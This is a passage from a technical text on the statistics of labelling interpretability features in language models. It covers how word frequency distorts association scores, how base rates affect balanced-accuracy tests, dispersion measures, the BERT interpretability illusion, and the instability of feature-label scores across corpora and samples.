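| The word "taken" | 1.5% | 50% | 5.6 bits |
| Passive participle | 93% | 78% | 6.3 bits |

A word list for this feature would contain "taken", "built", "written" and many more, each with a small share of the firings. A careful reader would see that they are all participles, but might not realise that the feature does not fire on "has taken". The tag makes this condition explicit. Mutual information hardly distinguishes the two properties, but precision shows which of them describes the feature.

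Semantic tags work in the same way. A program can assign "debt", "recession" and "poverty" to one category, which may stand out even if each word is too rare to do so alone. Position is even easier to measure, since a script can record how far each token is from the start of a sentence or a link. A language model can judge whether each passage has a property that no dictionary lists, such as sarcasm. Its answers can go into the table, but the resulting numbers are only as reliable as those answers.

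Tags let counting confirm more kinds of patterns, but someone has to think of the category first. A word list doesn't require this, because the candidates are simply the words in the vocabulary. Clarke and colleagues found the web-address pattern, which a table of grammatical tags would not have shown, by plotting the activity of the whole group and noticing that the points were arranged by position.

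## How frequency distorts the picture

A word's association score depends on both how common the word is and how strongly it is associated with the feature, so two sound measures can rank the same words in opposite orders. Frequency also matters when an analyst tests a feature's label, because the same error rates have different consequences for a feature that fires often than for one that rarely fires.

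### Rare words and common words

Suppose that the windows around a feature's firings cover 1,000 tokens in a corpus of a million. Three words occur in those windows more often than chance predicts:

| Word | In the corpus | In the windows | Expected by chance | Mutual information | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 9.97 bits | 28 |
| A fairly common word | 500 | 200 | 0.5 | 8.64 bits | 2,130 |
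| "the" | 60,000 | 110 | 60 | 0.87 bits | 36 |

Mutual information ranks the rare word first, while G² ranks it last, behind even "the", which is less than twice as common in the windows as in the corpus as a whole. Mutual information depends only on the ratio of the actual count to the expected one, which is 1,000 for the rare word and 400 for the fairly common one. G² multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by the actual count, so the fairly common word, with 200 occurrences, scores much higher than the rare word, with 2.

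The rare word's score is less impressive than it looks. Any word that occurs only once in the corpus, inside a window, also scores 9.97 bits, the maximum for this feature. Corpora contain many words that occur only once. If this one has 20,000 of them, about 20 will fall inside the windows by chance and tie with the rare word for the highest score. Each will also have a G² of 13.8, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the analyst would need a higher cut-off to exclude them using G².

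Stefanowitsch (2020), in *Corpus linguistics*, uses 20 pairs of an adjective and a horse-like animal from the British National Corpus to demonstrate the problem. The five pairs with the highest mutual information, led by "jumped-up jackass", occur once each, while "Trojan horse", which occurs 37 times, comes eighth. By G², "Trojan horse" is first and "rocking horse" second. Stefanowitsch then imagines that someone had written "tomfool onager" once, and that neither word occurred anywhere else in the corpus. The pair would rank first by mutual information, at 26.55 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of words in the corpus (98 million), but eighth by G².

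### Association or frequency

Stefanowitsch advises against using mutual information without a pressing reason. Gries (2022), in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, argues almost the opposite, that mutual information measures association while G² mostly measures frequency.

Among nouns that follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the same corpus, the logarithm of how often a pair occurs accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in G², depending on the adjective. The log odds ratio, which Gries treats as a pure measure of association, accounts for only 3% to 6%. The odds ratio is ad/bc in the two-by-two table, where d is the number of tokens with neither the firing nor the property. Mutual information follows the log odds ratio almost exactly and barely varies with frequency.

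Keyness has the same problem. In a collection of speeches from the 2016 US presidential campaign, "hillaryclinton", from a web address, occurs 26 times in Clinton's speeches and never in Trump's. "About" occurs 579 times in Clinton's speeches and 1,386 times in Trump's, which are almost four times as long in total. The two words have nearly identical G² values, 81.6 and 81.7, but odds ratios of about 202 and 1.6.

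These results show that G² is a bad way to rank associations by strength, though not that it is a bad test. Gries suggests that researchers have kept ranking with it because frequent combinations are familiar, so a list that puts them first looks right. A list of a feature's collocates could easily mislead researchers in the same way.

Linguists had already argued about a related measure, the p-value of Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no association. The statistician Küchenhoff (2015) called it an inadequate measure of association and recommended the odds ratio. Gries (2015) had rejected earlier criticisms by Küchenhoff and a co-author, but by 2022 he too preferred the odds ratio.

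Jeaco (2023), in *How can we communicate (visually) what we (usually) mean by collocation*, criticizes that preference. He argues that another frequency count strongly influences both the odds ratio and a new measure that Gries proposes, which places a pair's score between the lowest and highest values that the two words' frequencies allow. He also doubts that the warnings apply to many kinds of corpus research.

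One of Gries's own examples partly supports this reply. Many researchers count a pair as a collocation if its mutual information is at least 3 bits. "Quick advance", which occurs once, scores 3.37 and qualifies, while "quick time", which occurs 19 times, scores 2.21 and does not. After rescaling, "quick time" is 51% of the way up its range and "quick advance" only 23%. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Gries uses a count of 0.1 for the lowest value. Both ranges are then 14.7 bits wide, so in this case each pair's position depends only on how often it occurs, and the corrected score measures frequency rather than association.

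The odds ratio does not solve the problem of rare words either. In the table above, the log odds ratio is about 8.5 for the word that occurs twice and 6.7 for the word that occurs 500 times, after adding 0.5 to each cell to avoid dividing by zero. Reporting frequency and association as two separate numbers, as Gries recommends, is therefore more useful than choosing a different formula. *The role, and the 'partialing out', of frequency* (Gries, 2024) extends the discussion to keyness and dispersion.

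### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum count. Requiring two occurrences in the windows would remove the 20 chance words from the example, but it would also remove any word that appears only once and has a real connection to the feature. It would not remove a name repeated in a single article.

A prior, such as the imaginary text in the keyness example, lowers the scores of rare words without removing them. A simpler version adds one imaginary occurrence to both the actual count, O, and the expected count, E:

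adjusted score = log₂[(O + 1) / (E + 1)]

For the word that occurs twice, this is log₂(3 / 1.002), or 1.6 bits. The score for the fairly common word falls much less, from 8.64 bits to 7.1, and the score for "the" hardly changes.

A confidence interval serves a similar purpose. The rare word occurs only twice, both times inside the windows, so its true share could be as low as 16%. The fairly common word occurs 500 times, 200 of them inside the windows, so its true share could be as low as 36%. Ranking words by the lower end of the interval puts the fairly common word first.

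| Word | Mutual information | With the prior | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 9.97 bits | 1.6 bits | 7.3 bits |
| A fairly common word | 8.64 bits | 7.1 bits | 8.5 bits |
| "the" | 0.87 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.6 bits |

These intervals assume that occurrences are independent, but words from the same passage are not. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a study of neurons in GPT-2 Small, deals with this by resampling whole sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of single tokens. It also tests whether neurons fire unusually often on certain kinds of token, and allows for the number of tests by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 3,072, the number of neurons in the layer. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidate words would likewise give the higher cut-off that a long list needs.

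It seems best to report the count, the mutual information with its interval, and G² in separate columns for each of a feature's collocates. A reader learns more from "inside the windows 200 times out of 500, about 400 times the rate expected by chance" than from any single score.

### What a balanced test leaves out

Frequency also distorts the scoring of labels. Suppose a scorer uses a label to predict which passages activate a feature, and it accepts 90% of the passages that do and 5% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 92.5% of the time. But if one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, a million passages include 1,000 that activate it and 999,000 that don't. The scorer accepts 900 of the first group and 49,950 of the second, so only 1.8% of the passages it accepts activate the feature.

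In general, if p is the share of passages on which the feature fires, h the share of those that the scorer accepts, and e the share of the others that it accepts by mistake, then

share of accepted passages that fire = hp / [hp + e(1 − p)]

| The feature fires on | Accepted passages that really fire |
|---|---|
| 1 passage in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

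The balanced score is 92.5% in every row. By the definitions used for the two-by-two table, the label's precision also stays constant, at 90%, but its recall falls from 95% to 0.2%. Papers that treat the label as a prediction of the feature often swap the two names, so it helps to check how each paper defines them.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) defines balanced accuracy as the average of the share of firing examples that the scorer accepts and the share of non-firing examples that it rejects. Each share counts for half, however rare the feature is, so using unequal numbers of firing and non-firing examples does not remove the problem if researchers report balanced accuracy.

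In principle, an analyst could take both rates from a balanced test and put the feature's real firing rate into the formula. But a usable label for a rare feature needs an extremely low rate of false acceptances, which a small test cannot measure. Chen describes test runs stored on Neuronpedia with 20 firing examples and five non-firing ones. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten non-firing sentences per feature. The tests in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had up to 64 non-firing examples. The next table covers tests of these sizes and two larger ones. It gives the highest rate of false acceptances that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a scorer rejecting every non-firing example in the test. The last column assumes that the scorer also accepts 90% of firing passages and that the feature fires on one passage in 1,000.

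| Non-firing examples, all rejected | False acceptances could still be up to | Accepted passages that fire could be as few as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3,300 | 0.09% | 50% |

A label that makes no mistakes on 100 non-firing passages could therefore still be wrong about 97% of the passages it picks out. Showing that it is right about at least half of them would take about 3,300 non-firing passages without a mistake.

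Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show which scores hide such errors. They take a correct label and either remove half of the examples that fit it or add random ones until twice as many fit. A sound score should fall in both cases. Balanced accuracy nearly always fell when the label became too narrow, but in tests on real neurons it fell only 54% of the time when the label became too broad.

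When a feature is rare, balanced accuracy barely penalizes a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000. A label that fits exactly those passages has a balanced accuracy of 100%. A label that fits those passages and an equal number of others has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%, because it wrongly fits only 0.1% of the passages where the feature doesn't fire. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because half of the passages that fit the broader label are wrong. F1, the Jaccard index and ordinary correlation all passed both tests, but correlation failed when half of the examples came from the strongest activations and half were random, which is how Bills and colleagues chose theirs.

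However, in another experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 on neurons whose function was already known. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy reached 0.80, F1 0.81 and correlation 0.88. Most of the incorrect labels were probably unrelated to the neuron, and balanced accuracy can detect those. It is much less useful for choosing between "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" and "the word *stop*".

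Balanced tests take few resources to run, and they are still a reasonable way to discard bad labels, or to compare two labels for one feature if neither is too broad. But they are a poor guide to what happens when someone searches a large collection for text that fits the label.

### Features that fire very often

Dense features, at one extreme, are usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Base rates cause fewer problems for them, but they are hard to label for other reasons. A random sample of lines from a feature that fires on 30% of all tokens looks much like a random sample of text. Association scores are also low, because even a word that occurs only where the feature fires is just 3.3 times (1/0.3) as common there as in the whole corpus, which gives a mutual information of 1.7 bits. No word can reach the linguists' 3-bit threshold for a feature that fires on more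 than one token in eight.

Two dense features may overlap heavily just by chance. Balogh points out that two unrelated neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens have a Jaccard index of about 0.90. Some of the neurons in that study reached 0.998, but the comparison with chance was necessary to show that they fire together more often than unrelated neurons would.

Dense features might be accidents of training, with nothing to label. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took the directions of an autoencoder's dense features, removed everything along those directions from the model's activity, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. This is strong evidence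 that dense features reflect something in the model's activity, although it does not show what.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds, most of which a list of words would not reveal:

- Some features follow position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The researchers found them by correlating activity with those distances over 5,000 texts.
- Some affect how certain the model is about the next token. They are hard to interpret from the text on which they fire, but removing one of them noticeably changed how widely the model spread its predictions.
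- Some promote tokens with a particular first letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R".
- Some seem to follow whatever a passage is about. One pair responded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and to healthcare and a press conference in another.

The last kind challenges the idea of a label. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of a pair, and a language model judged which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the casino pair, 4% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. They can't rule out that the features have a general meaning too abstract to recognise. If the features have no such meaning, any label would be true of only one text at a time.

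Many dense features also come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions, so one is active when the other is not. An analyst should read the examples of both together, as two ends of one scale.

Whether a feature counts as dense also depends on the corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) reports that 540 of the two million features in Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoders fire on more than 10% of the tokens in one language and much less often in others. If such a feature fires on 30% of Thai tokens and nowhere else, it fires on only 0.03% of the tokens in a web corpus that is 0.1% Thai.

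The choice of corpus can also make a label inaccurate. The explainer described one English-specific feature as responding to "conversational and narrative fragments, including idiomatic expressions, filler words, discourse markers" and much else. It may have missed that the feature is specific to English because the published examples are all in English. Adding non-English lines on which the feature does not fire would provide the missing contrast.

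Scorers accepted, on average, 64% of the examples on which these features fired, and 85% of the examples they accepted were ones on which the feature fired. On a balanced test, those figures imply that scorers wrongly accepted about 11% of the examples on which the feature did not fire. At the same error rates, a feature that fires on one passage in 1,000 would fire on only 0.6% of accepted passages. In text in the right language, where Andrylie and colleagues required each feature to fire in at least 98% of examples, the feature would fire on nearly all accepted passages.

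### Features that almost never fire

At the other extreme, a feature may fire too rarely to give enough lines to read. Van der Ben and colleagues wanted 250 active features per experiment. To get them, they drew 300 at random from an autoencoder for Pythia, but 2,000 from one for Apertus, another open model. They required only one firing example per feature, so some labels were based on fewer than the intended ten. Average scores from such a study cover only the features that fired on the chosen corpus, and these features may be a small part of the whole set.

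Rare features also tend to get the weakest tests. When firing examples were scarce, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* reduced the number of non-firing examples to match. A feature with six firing examples would then be tested on only six non-firing ones, and rejecting all six is still consistent with a false acceptance rate as high as 39%. Non-firing text is plentiful, and a rare feature needs more of it than a common one, so it would be better to use unequal numbers and report the rates for firing and non-firing examples separately.

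Some features seem never to fire, and researchers call these dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of features were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

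A sample of 10 million tokens is too small to distinguish dead features, which never fire, from very rare ones. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in the sample, and one that fires once in a billion has a 99% chance. The kind of text also matters, since a feature for Thai would seem dead in a sample that contained no Thai.

### Concepts without a feature

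A concept's frequency affects whether it has a feature. Templeton and colleagues studied this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a phrase naming each concept and took the five features most active on the phrase's last token. The model then wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept.

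The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have a feature. Concepts consistently had an even chance of having one when their frequency was a little below 1 divided by the number of live features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of a feature.

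An autoencoder's features can leave out much of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Some of the missing boroughs may have had features outside the top five, or features with poor labels. Others may not need their own feature, because a combination of broader features can identify them. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City.

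In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed the autoencoder's training data but not the language model. They started with a general autoencoder of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of web text that a search had identified as related to physics. For comparison, they trained another copy further on general web text. They counted a word from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one feature promoted most. The specialised autoencoder covered a much larger share of the rare words.

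A feature that promotes a word is only rough evidence that the autoencoder has a feature for the concept, and Muhamed and colleagues tested only two subjects, physics and toxic language. But both autoencoders had the same number of features and described the same model, so the rare words that only one covered cannot have been missing from the model. Someone looking for a rare concept may find it more practical to train an existing autoencoder further on relevant text than to train one with a billion features.

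As the borough figure illustrates, a missing feature is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. Suppose an autoencoder has features for 60% of the concepts of a certain kind that a model represents, and for none that the model doesn't represent. Someone who was 90% sure that the model represented a particular concept of that kind, and then found no feature for it, should still be 78% sure. For concepts well below the frequency threshold, where hardly any have a feature, failing to find one should barely change anyone's estimate.

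## Whether a pattern holds across texts and corpora

"Enormous" and "staining" each occur 37 times in the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of American English from the 1960s. "Enormous" appears in 36 of the samples, while every case of "staining" comes from a single one (Gries 2020, *Analyzing Dispersion*). The words are equally frequent but differ in dispersion, which is how evenly an item's occurrences are spread over the parts of a corpus. A feature's firings have a dispersion too. If most of them come from one text, a label that fits most of them may describe only that text.

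### One document, many firings

Association measures treat every token as a separate piece of evidence, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. Take a corpus of 500 documents and a million tokens, and a feature that fires in 200 of the documents. The windows around its firings cover 10,000 tokens. Some word occurs 37 times in the corpus, and 30 of those occurrences fall inside the windows. They could all come from one document. Or each could come from a different document, with the seven outside the windows in documents where the feature never fires. G² is the same in both cases if an analyst counts tokens, but not if the analyst sorts the 500 documents by whether they contain the word and whether the feature fires in them:

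| Where the 37 occurrences are | G², counting tokens | G², counting documents |
|---|---|---|
| All in one document | 241 | 1.8 |
| In 37 different documents | 241 | 28 |

If we count documents rather than tokens, the word that comes from a single text falls below the usual threshold of 3.84. Counting documents is safer, but it gives a document with one firing as much weight as a document with fifty. As a compromise, statistical models can use every token while allowing the rate to vary from text to text. *Modeling clustered frequency data I* (2025) compares several such models for texts of similar length.

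Lines from one document are also worth less to a reader. If an analyst reads n lines, with m from each document, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent lines. Here ρ is 0 if lines from the same document are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all the same in the respect that matters. With 300 lines, 30 from each of ten documents, and a ρ of 0.5, the result is about 19. If all 300 lines fitted a label, counterexamples could still make up about 14% of firings, not the 1% that 300 independent lines would allow.

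The right unit of analysis is sometimes larger than a document. *Unbalanced distributions and their consequences* (2025) uses the word "actually" in recorded British conversation to show how a few speakers who contribute a large share of a corpus can distort a result if the analysis ignores who was speaking. In web text, a website that puts the same template on thousands of pages might have the same effect.

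Newspaper corpora often contain exact copies of texts, as Bednarek and Lee explain in *Deduplicating corpora* (2026), because papers print the same agency reports and publish articles both on paper and online. Their software deletes identical texts automatically, then shows near-identical pairs side by side so that a person can decide whether to delete one. Copies especially distort lists of a feature's top activations. A model that reads from left to right gives the same activation to the same token after the same text, so if a passage appears twenty times in full and activates a feature strongly, its copies can take all of the top twenty places. The pattern would then look consistent to a reader even though it came from a single example. Copies can also end up in both the examples used to write a feature's label and the passages used to test it.

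Researchers can't check afterwards whether a pattern holds across texts and corpora if they discard the record of where each passage came from. Labelling pipelines cut text into short stretches, so two examples may be neighbouring pieces of one article. The pipelines could easily store a document number and a source with each stretch.

### Three measures of dispersion

Suppose a corpus has four parts of equal size, and a feature fires 900 times in the first, 50 times in each of the next two, and never in the fourth. Gries gives formulas for several measures that could describe this distribution.

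Range is the number of parts in which the item occurs at least once, here three out of four. It is easy to understand but crude, since one firing in a part counts as much as 900.

Juilland's D, which lexicographers have used since the 1960s, compares the item's rates in the different parts:

D = 1 − (σ / μ) / √(n − 1)

where μ is the mean of the rates, σ is their standard deviation and n is the number of parts. A perfectly even item scores 1, and an item found in only one part scores 0. The feature scores 0.13.

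Gries's own measure, the deviation of proportions (DP), compares each part's share of the occurrences with its share of the corpus:

DP = ½ Σ |v_i / f − s_i|

Here v_i is the number of occurrences in part i, f is the total number of occurrences, and s_i is the part's share of the corpus. For the feature, this is

½ (|0.90 − 0.25| + |0.05 − 0.25| + |0.05 − 0.25| + |0 − 0.25|) = 0.65

A value of 0.65 means that 65% of the firings would have to move to another part to make the distribution even. The highest possible value is 0.75, which is 1 minus the share of the smallest part, and it would occur if that part contained every firing. Dividing 0.65 by this maximum gives a scaled score of 0.87.

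DP accounts for differences in the size of the parts. If the first part made up 85% of the corpus and the others 5% each, the same firings would have a DP of only 0.05, because the first part would contain most of the text as well as most of the firings. A high DP means an uneven distribution, while a high D means an even one, so a reader needs to know the direction of the scale. The software package tlda avoids this confusion by giving even distributions high scores on every measure, according to its guide *Dispersion analysis*.

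All three results depend on how the analyst divides the corpus. A feature could fire equally often in four collections even if all its firings in each collection come from one document. Dispersion is therefore worth calculating twice, once over a few large sources and once over documents.

### What the measures respond to

Juilland's D has a serious flaw: it tends to rise when the same corpus is divided into more parts. Gries illustrates this with an example from a 2016 study by Biber and colleagues. If a word occurs evenly throughout one tenth of a corpus and nowhere else, D is 0 when the corpus is divided into 10 parts and 0.905 when it is divided into 1,000. DP is 0.9 in both cases. A corpus for studying features may have tens of thousands of documents, so D would make almost any feature look evenly spread.

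DP and most other dispersion measures also largely reflect a word's frequency, as Gries shows in *What do (most of) our dispersion measures measure (most)?* (2022). In the Brown Corpus, the logarithm of frequency accounts for between 81% and 96% of the variation in twelve dispersion scores. "Enormous" is spread almost as evenly as possible, but its DP is 0.93, not far from the 0.998 of "staining", because a word that occurs 37 times has to be absent from at least 463 of the 500 samples. Using simulated data, Sönning and Egbert found in *Sensitivity of dispersion measures to distributional patterns and corpus design* (2026) that frequency affected the scores about as much as evenness did, and that the average length of the texts also mattered.

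This is a practical problem for features, since most are rare. A feature that fires once in each of 30 documents, out of 10,000 equally long ones, has a DP of 0.997. If all its firings came from one document, its DP would be 0.9999, and both values round to 1.00 at two decimal places.

Gries's solution is the same kind of rescaling that he proposes for association. It places the DP between the lowest and highest values that the item's frequency allows in that corpus:

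adjusted DP = (DP − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

"Enormous" then scores 0.04 and "staining" 0.999. The 30 firings in separate documents would score 0, and the 30 in one document would score 1. For the feature with 1,000 firings in four equal parts, the lowest possible DP is 0, so the adjusted score is still 0.87. The adjustment matters when there are few firings compared with the number of parts.

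Across six corpora, frequency still accounts for 27% to 60% of the variation in the adjusted score, which Gries attributes to a real tendency for common words to be more widespread. He also tested whether the score helps predict how quickly people recognise spoken words. Together with frequency, it predicted this better than any of the older measures, though all the improvements were small.

*Frequency-adjusted dispersion scores*, another guide to the tlda package, warns that the extremes are unrealistic, since the most uneven distribution may require a text of one word repeated thousands of times. The extremes also depend on whether "dispersed" means that an item occurs in many parts or that it occurs in proportion to their size. If the parts vary greatly in length, as web pages do, some adjusted scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The guide advises against adjusting Juilland's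 D then, but considers DP safe if the extremes are defined by proportion.

Some dictionary-makers multiply frequency by dispersion to get a single "adjusted frequency", which Gries calls a mistake. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, "pull" occurs 750 times and "chairman" 1,939 times, but their adjusted frequencies are nearly equal (375 and 368) because "chairman" is concentrated in far fewer recordings. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) adds that this method applies one correction to the whole count, although the bursts that inflate it come from particular texts. A feature's firing rate and dispersion score are likewise better reported separately, because they measure different things and neither can be recovered from their product.

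### An illusion in BERT

A feature's label can also depend on which corpus the examples come from, even if that corpus is large and varied. The best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), predates sparse autoencoders for language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the final layer of BERT, a 2018 model that represents a whole sentence as 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, drawn from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels.

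The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a clear pattern in each of three corpora, but the patterns differed, so each corpus would have led to a different label. In the Quora corpus, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering collection, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket or a bag.

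To see how common this was, the team collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. They did the same for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones, though they knew which collection it came from.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
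|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there was no reason to think that those directions represented anything in the model. A clear pattern in ten top examples was therefore no evidence that a neuron was a special unit of meaning.

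Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of the model's internal space, so a simple classifier could distinguish them using only the 768 numbers. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Third, the six readers varied greatly in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 0.56 per direction and another 1.6. Unusual sentences also contributed. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences most distant from the rest supplied 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them.

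Some directions did have a meaning that held across all four collections. The team divided each neuron's activations into fifths and checked whether common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is small but above chance, since a steady trend should appear by chance only 1.7% of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. Other directions had a meaning that held only within a collection, and it was impossible to tell the two kinds apart from the top ten sentences.

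These results do not transfer directly to features. Every BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so it has a top ten in any collection, even an irrelevant one. A sparse feature is zero on most text and may not fire at all in a corpus that lacks the property it represents. This gives readers a warning that the BERT team did not have, if the page shows how often and how strongly the feature fires in each corpus. A list of the ten strongest examples from each corpus, without those numbers, would hide the warning.

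### How stable the scores of features are

The most systematic test for features so far is the July 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues. They asked whether the scores of labels stay the same when researchers change things that ought not to matter much. They used autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, calculated all four of the usual scores, and changed one thing at a time:

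- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (a collection of cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each
- the draw, with five random sets of ten examples from a feature's 100 strongest passages
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with the original label and three paraphrases of it

For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the variation between features divided by the total variation:

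ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score under all conditions, and about 0 if the scores change so much that no lasting differences between features remain. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good. Each cell lists the figure for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
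|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to any score except fuzzing, and detection scores also remained reliable when the explainer changed. But no score was reliable when the corpus or the sample of examples changed. A researcher who repeated the work with ten other strong examples from the same corpus would get largely different simulation scores.

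The team also divided the variation among its causes, including which of three autoencoder designs was used. The draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores according to the main text, and 50% according to the appendix. The design accounts for less than 7% according to the text and 2% according to the appendix. Its largest share for any score was for detection on Apertus, at 11% or 15%. The percentages cover only the variation caused by what the team changed, and leave out lasting differences between features. Even so, when a paper compares two designs using one corpus and one draw, the difference it reports could easily come from the choice of examples.

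The draw can change a feature's score even when the label barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for testing. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether their scores are reliable by checking whether their labels agree.

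The mean simulation score over all features also varied between draws. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If chance had affected each feature separately, its effects would have nearly cancelled out in an average over 150 or more features. Shifts this large, in the same order for both models, probably come from something that all the features in a draw had in common, such as how the software picked the test passages. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as unreliability, even if it leaves the ranking of features unchanged.

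But the rankings were also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features under each condition and compared the overlap between lists with that expected by chance. For simulation, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus. After paraphrasing, it was 28 and 44 times the chance level. A shared shift therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and anyone who picks the "most interpretable" features from one draw is choosing them more or less at random. The corpora were also small, at 320,000 tokens each, and more test passages per feature might well make the scores steadier.

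### Specialised or mislabelled

Differences in scores between corpora are harder to interpret than differences between samples from the same corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a feature which scores differently on Wikipedia and the Pile may belong to one domain, in which case the difference reflects the feature rather than measurement error. They reply that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both of which are general web text. According to their main text, the top ten features by simulation overlapped between these two corpora 0.68 times as much as chance would predict, on both models.

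This reply is weaker than it looks. In the appendix, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora for Pythia, with a margin of error from 0 to 2.63, and the figure for Apertus is 0.97. Two random lists of ten from the 190 features in Pythia's corpus test would share only about half a feature on average, so a value a little below 1 shows no sign of agreement, but it doesn't show that the corpora disagree more than chance. The top-ten lists for detection overlapped 4 times as much as chance on Pythia and 9 times as much on Apertus. The Pile also contains books, code and academic papers, which C4 mostly lacks, so domain differences could still explain part of the result.

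The labels show both possibilities. One Pythia feature received labels about bacteria on the Pile, diseases on C4 and Wikipedia, and computer viruses on GitHub. All four labels involve infection, so each is right but too narrow. An Apertus feature was labelled as headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, statements attributed to someone on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. These have nothing obvious in common, but all four simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82. This is uncomfortably similar to neuron 221, except that here each label also scored well.

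One way to tell whether a label is right in general or describes only the local examples is to score every label on every corpus, which gives sixteen results for four corpora. A label that is right in general should keep its score on the other corpora wherever the feature fires. Van der Ben and colleagues appear to have scored each label only on the corpus it came from.

Counts of firings can help as well, if the analyst also counts how often the labelled property occurs. Suppose that the four equal parts in the earlier example are medical papers, news, novels and code, and that the feature's label is "names of diseases". It fires 900, 50, 50 and 0 times. Here are three situations that would all produce those counts:

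| What the feature represents | Measure | Medical | News | Novels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
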